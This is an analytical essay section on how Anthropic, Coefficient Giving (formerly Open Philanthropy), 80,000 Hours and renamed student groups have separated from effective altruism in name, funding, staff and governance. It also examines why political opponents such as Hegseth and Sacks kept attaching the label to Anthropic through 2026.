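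### The ties that remain

A few days after the WIRED article, a pseudonymous member of the effective altruism forum listed Anthropic's connections with the movement in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025). The title is adapted from the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman.

Many of the ties on the list are older than Anthropic. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. He once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, while he and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge and used to be married to MacAskill. A commenter added that Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism".

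Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest donors. This tie has weakened, because FTX's estate sold its shares and Anthropic now gets its money from customers and ordinary investors. But the movement may soon receive money from people who own Anthropic shares. One commenter guessed in 2025 that people sympathetic to effective altruism held between $5 billion and $30 billion of the shares, or perhaps more. Another pointed out that this gives the movement a conflict of interest. Charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff may criticize the company too gently, or its rivals too harshly. An official who knows this has a reason to discount what the charities say about AI policy.

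Anthropic also strengthened one of its ties to effective altruism shortly before the WIRED article. Karnofsky joined its technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety. The company didn't announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it after he updated his LinkedIn profile, as Fortune (2025) reported in February.

The most important tie in March 2025 was in Anthropic's governance. The company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some of its directors. burner2 named three trustees: Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Bahl is the weakest example, since she worked in global health before effective altruism existed, and taking a donor's money doesn't make someone a member of the donor's movement. Robinson's position is much harder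 to dismiss, because he ran the movement's main organisation while also having a formal role in overseeing Anthropic.

### Whether the denials were candid

burner2 didn't think that Anthropic needed to call itself an effective altruist organisation, or that the Amodeis had to accept the label. The complaint was that their answers implied there were no strong ties. They could simply have said that many people at the company were motivated by the movement's principles. burner2 trusted them less as a result, and worried that they might also be evasive when more was at stake.

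Commenters argued most sharply about whether the president of a leading AI company was being honest when she said "I'm not the expert". One reader found it hard to see this as anything but a lie, given whom she had married. Another replied that nobody should assume a person is an expert on something because their spouse is. Some readers thought it was unfair to bring up a wedding website, while others thought someone in her position had to expect more scrutiny than an ordinary colleague.

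An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave a more balanced account. The employee knew many colleagues who also identified as effective altruists, and thought the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee found the quotations misleading on their own, but sympathised with anyone facing a journalist who might search their past statements for hypocrisy.

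The best defence of the denials is that past involvement, friendship and shared concerns don't make a company part of a movement. One commenter distinguished between a company that happens to be full of Mormons and one that calls itself a Mormon company. Another argued that the Amodeis and Askell were describing themselves accurately, because they no longer identified with a particular community even if they still wanted to do good. The pledges were more than ten years old, and another early signatory had since rejected the movement. WIRED had also described some of the ties just before quoting the denials, so its readers saw both.

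Effective altruists also have little control over what Anthropic does. Some of the company's fiercest opponents belong to the movement, and they would have less to object to if the movement could direct it. One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing Anthropic's jobs and the organisers of EA Global to bar the company, arguing that it was helping to speed up the AI race.

This defence works for "I don't identify with that terminology", because people are entitled to stop identifying with a movement. It works less well for "outdated term", because Daniela Amodei's husband had co-founded two of the movement's most important institutions, both still active, and the head of CEA was one of her company's trustees. Askell acknowledged that the company employed effective altruists but understated how much the movement had shaped it. Her remark and Daniela Amodei's could mislead a reader who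 knew nothing else, even if every word was defensible. Daniela Amodei's later comparison with political ideology is much better because she admits the overlap.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy announced on 18 November 2025, three years after FTX failed, that it was now called Coefficient Giving. Its leaders gave reasons for the change other than escaping effective altruism's reputation.

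Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving mainly because it had started to work for more donors. For most of its history it had acted as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Many outsiders still thought the two were the same. By early 2025, advising other philanthropists was a core part of its work, and its leaders wanted a name that would show this. Another reason was that people confused it with better-known organisations.

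The word "open" had become awkward too. When the founders chose the name in 2014, they published notes of nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they found this impractical as the organisation grew. In February 2025 the leadership team decided to look for a new name but to keep the old one if they found nothing better. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", the number that multiplies a quantity in algebra. The staff liked that "co" evoked collaboration and "efficient" evoked their focus on cost-effectiveness.

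These reasons fit what the organisation was doing. Coefficient Giving (2025), an essay by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that the organisation directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025. Its programmes became funds that other donors can join. Worry about effective altruism's reputation may also have contributed, since Berger had convened the 2023 working group that discussed the subject. Neither announcement uses the phrase "effective altruism", although the organisation helped to fund the movement. But the old name didn't mention the movement either, and an organisation trying to hide its link with effective altruists would have had good reason to avoid a new name containing "efficient".

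Very little else changed. Berger wrote that the mission was the same and that he expected the partnership with Good Ventures to grow. Staff still choose causes by the tests that effective altruists use. Berger also openly credited the organisation with having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015.

New donors could eventually make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the early signs are modest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly to global health. They gave this money before the renaming, so the new name can't have attracted it.

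The organisation has replaced its central grants database with a page of featured grants for each fund, which could make it harder to scrutinise. In 2023, Politico's reporters relied on Open Philanthropy's website to work out who was paying for the Horizon fellows. A reader who sees only featured grants might find it harder to add up what the organisation spends on AI policy, though the new fund pages name donors who agree to be named.

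### 80,000 Hours and the renamed local groups

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people use their careers to make the arrival of AGI go well, because its leaders thought AGI might come by 2030. It kept its existing advice on other causes online but planned to publish much less new advice on them. Most of Berger's working group had wanted 80,000 Hours to be more explicit about its focus on existential risk, and being open about its focus on AI lets readers know what its staff want them to work on.

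The turn to AI did not separate 80,000 Hours from effective altruism in name, funding or staff. Its name had never mentioned the movement, and Open Philanthropy had long been its largest donor. It had made a more formal break in December 2023, when it announced it would leave Effective Ventures, the parent charity it shared with CEA. The turn may even have led the public to associate the movement more closely with AI. If one of the best-known organisations to come out of effective altruism works almost entirely on AI, Robinson will find it harder to persuade people that the movement is about much else.

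Local groups have made the opposite change, keeping their causes and dropping the name. Reardon's partly fictional account of a retreat can't show how many groups have done this or what happened to them afterwards. A neutral name has some practical value, as Pham found with the speaker who objected to an event's name.

A neutral name can be informative or vague. If students rename their effective altruism group "AI Safety Society", newcomers learn what the members care about. They would learn less from a name like "Impact Club" (an invented example) than from the old one, and may feel misled when they discover who funds the group.

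### How far each case went

The table describes how separate each organisation is from effective altruism, whatever its reasons.

| Organisation | Name | Funding | Staff | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate: the company never used the movement's name, and its leaders reject the label | Mostly separate: customers and ordinary investors now provide the money | Partly separate: Karnofsky and other effective altruists work there | Partly separate: the head of CEA was a trustee in March 2025 |
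| Coefficient Giving | Separate: neither the old nor the new name mentions the movement | Mostly unchanged: more donors, but Good Ventures is still the main partner | Unchanged: Berger stayed in charge | Unchanged by the new name |
| 80,000 Hours | Separate: the name never mentioned the movement | Not separate: Open Philanthropy was long its largest donor | Not separate | Mostly separate: it decided in 2023 to leave Effective Ventures |
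| Renamed local groups | Separate | Unclear | Mostly unchanged in Reardon's example | Unclear |

All of these organisations are separate in name, which is the easiest way to separate, but none is separate in all four ways. Anthropic has gone furthest on funding, but it did so by becoming a very large business, which a charity can't copy. The attacks of 2026 therefore aren't evidence that complete separation fails, because none of these organisations had tried it.

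Even complete separation would not change an organisation's history. Anthropic could choose trustees with no connection to effective altruism, but Dario Amodei would still have signed a pledge in 2010 and his sister would still be married to Karnofsky. A company also can't reasonably dismiss employees because they give away a tenth of their income. An organisation founded today by people with no history in the movement could avoid most of this, but it would have to do without many of the people who know most about AI safety.

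### Why opponents kept using the label

Critics linked Anthropic to effective altruism well before the September memo. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, Orlowski (2026) argued in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that Anthropic's guidelines for Claude reflected a "misanthropic, ultra-utilitarian" effective altruist agenda. He claimed that the profile's aftermath had revealed an influence "previously kept well hidden". In fact, WIRED had described the connections almost a year earlier, but the company's denials made the accusation easier to believe, as burner2 and Reardon had warned.

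Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the label later that month, during his dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. His text, reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, accuses the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and mocks its "defective altruism". It dates from 27 February, and Amodei said on 5 March that he had written an internal message within hours of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO apologises for leaked memo criticising Trump*. Someone could share Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance without having heard of effective altruism. Hegseth was angry about the terms of a contract, and the movement's name helped him present those terms as a sect's doctrine.

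Other opponents used different labels. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through states run by Democrats, as 404 Media reported. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols, and Sacks objected to both positions. He also accused the company of pushing liberal ideology and attempting "regulatory capture", or getting regulators to serve a company's interests, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic replied by describing how it trains Claude to be even-handed about politics.

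A second hostile document reached the White House within days of the memo on effective altruism. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, describes a brief of unknown origin that accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and a long record of attacking Trump. It imitated Trump's style, answering Amodei's prediction about job losses with "WRONG!" As Curi describes it, the brief was about loyalty and party politics rather than effective altruist causes such as shrimp welfare and future generations.

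Within twelve months, opponents had called Anthropic woke, liberal, self-serving, effective altruist and Democratic. If it had cut every tie with effective altruism in 2024, they would have had one fewer label to use, but they would still have objected to its support for regulation and its restrictions on military use. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* traces part of the hostility to the company's advocacy for regulation. Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not reject SB 1047 outright, which set it apart from the technology investors and executives on the right who campaigned against the bill. It had also hired former Biden officials, which people in Washington noticed.

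The label was not arbitrary, though. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for slower development in September 2026, yet Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of the movement. Amodei had real ties to effective altruism, which Altman and Hassabis mostly lacked, but Musk had also spoken at an effective altruist conference. Unlike Musk, Amodei had fallen out badly with the administration that year, and Curi and Caputo report that Trump's circle already regarded him as the chief spokesperson for AI safety. These few cases suggest that opponents use the label when they have a quarrel with someone and can find a connection to effective altruism, so separation removes some of the connections but doesn't settle the quarrel.

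Opponents also kept track of Open Philanthropy after it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By 2026 the Bull Moose Project and The Stanford Review were both tracing money to it under the new name, which was easy because the organisation had announced the change publicly. A new name can still help with people who never investigate, such as a student choosing a club, but it offers much less protection against someone paid to look for links.

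It is hard to say how much the effective altruism label has hurt Anthropic. The Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk in March, but the dispute over Claude's restrictions is enough to explain that. Some months before the September memo, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird". Yet the two men had dinner on Sunday 27 September, three days after Axios reported the memo. Hours before the dinner, Trump had said of AI that he was for "Let's go and let's win", according to Constantin (2026), in *Let's go and let's win*.

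Curi explains that the White House could not easily ignore Amodei because his company was one of the few at the frontier of a technology Trump wanted America to lead, and it was about to go public. A small AI safety charity has no comparable influence, so an official who hears that it is "an EA group" can decline to meet its staff.
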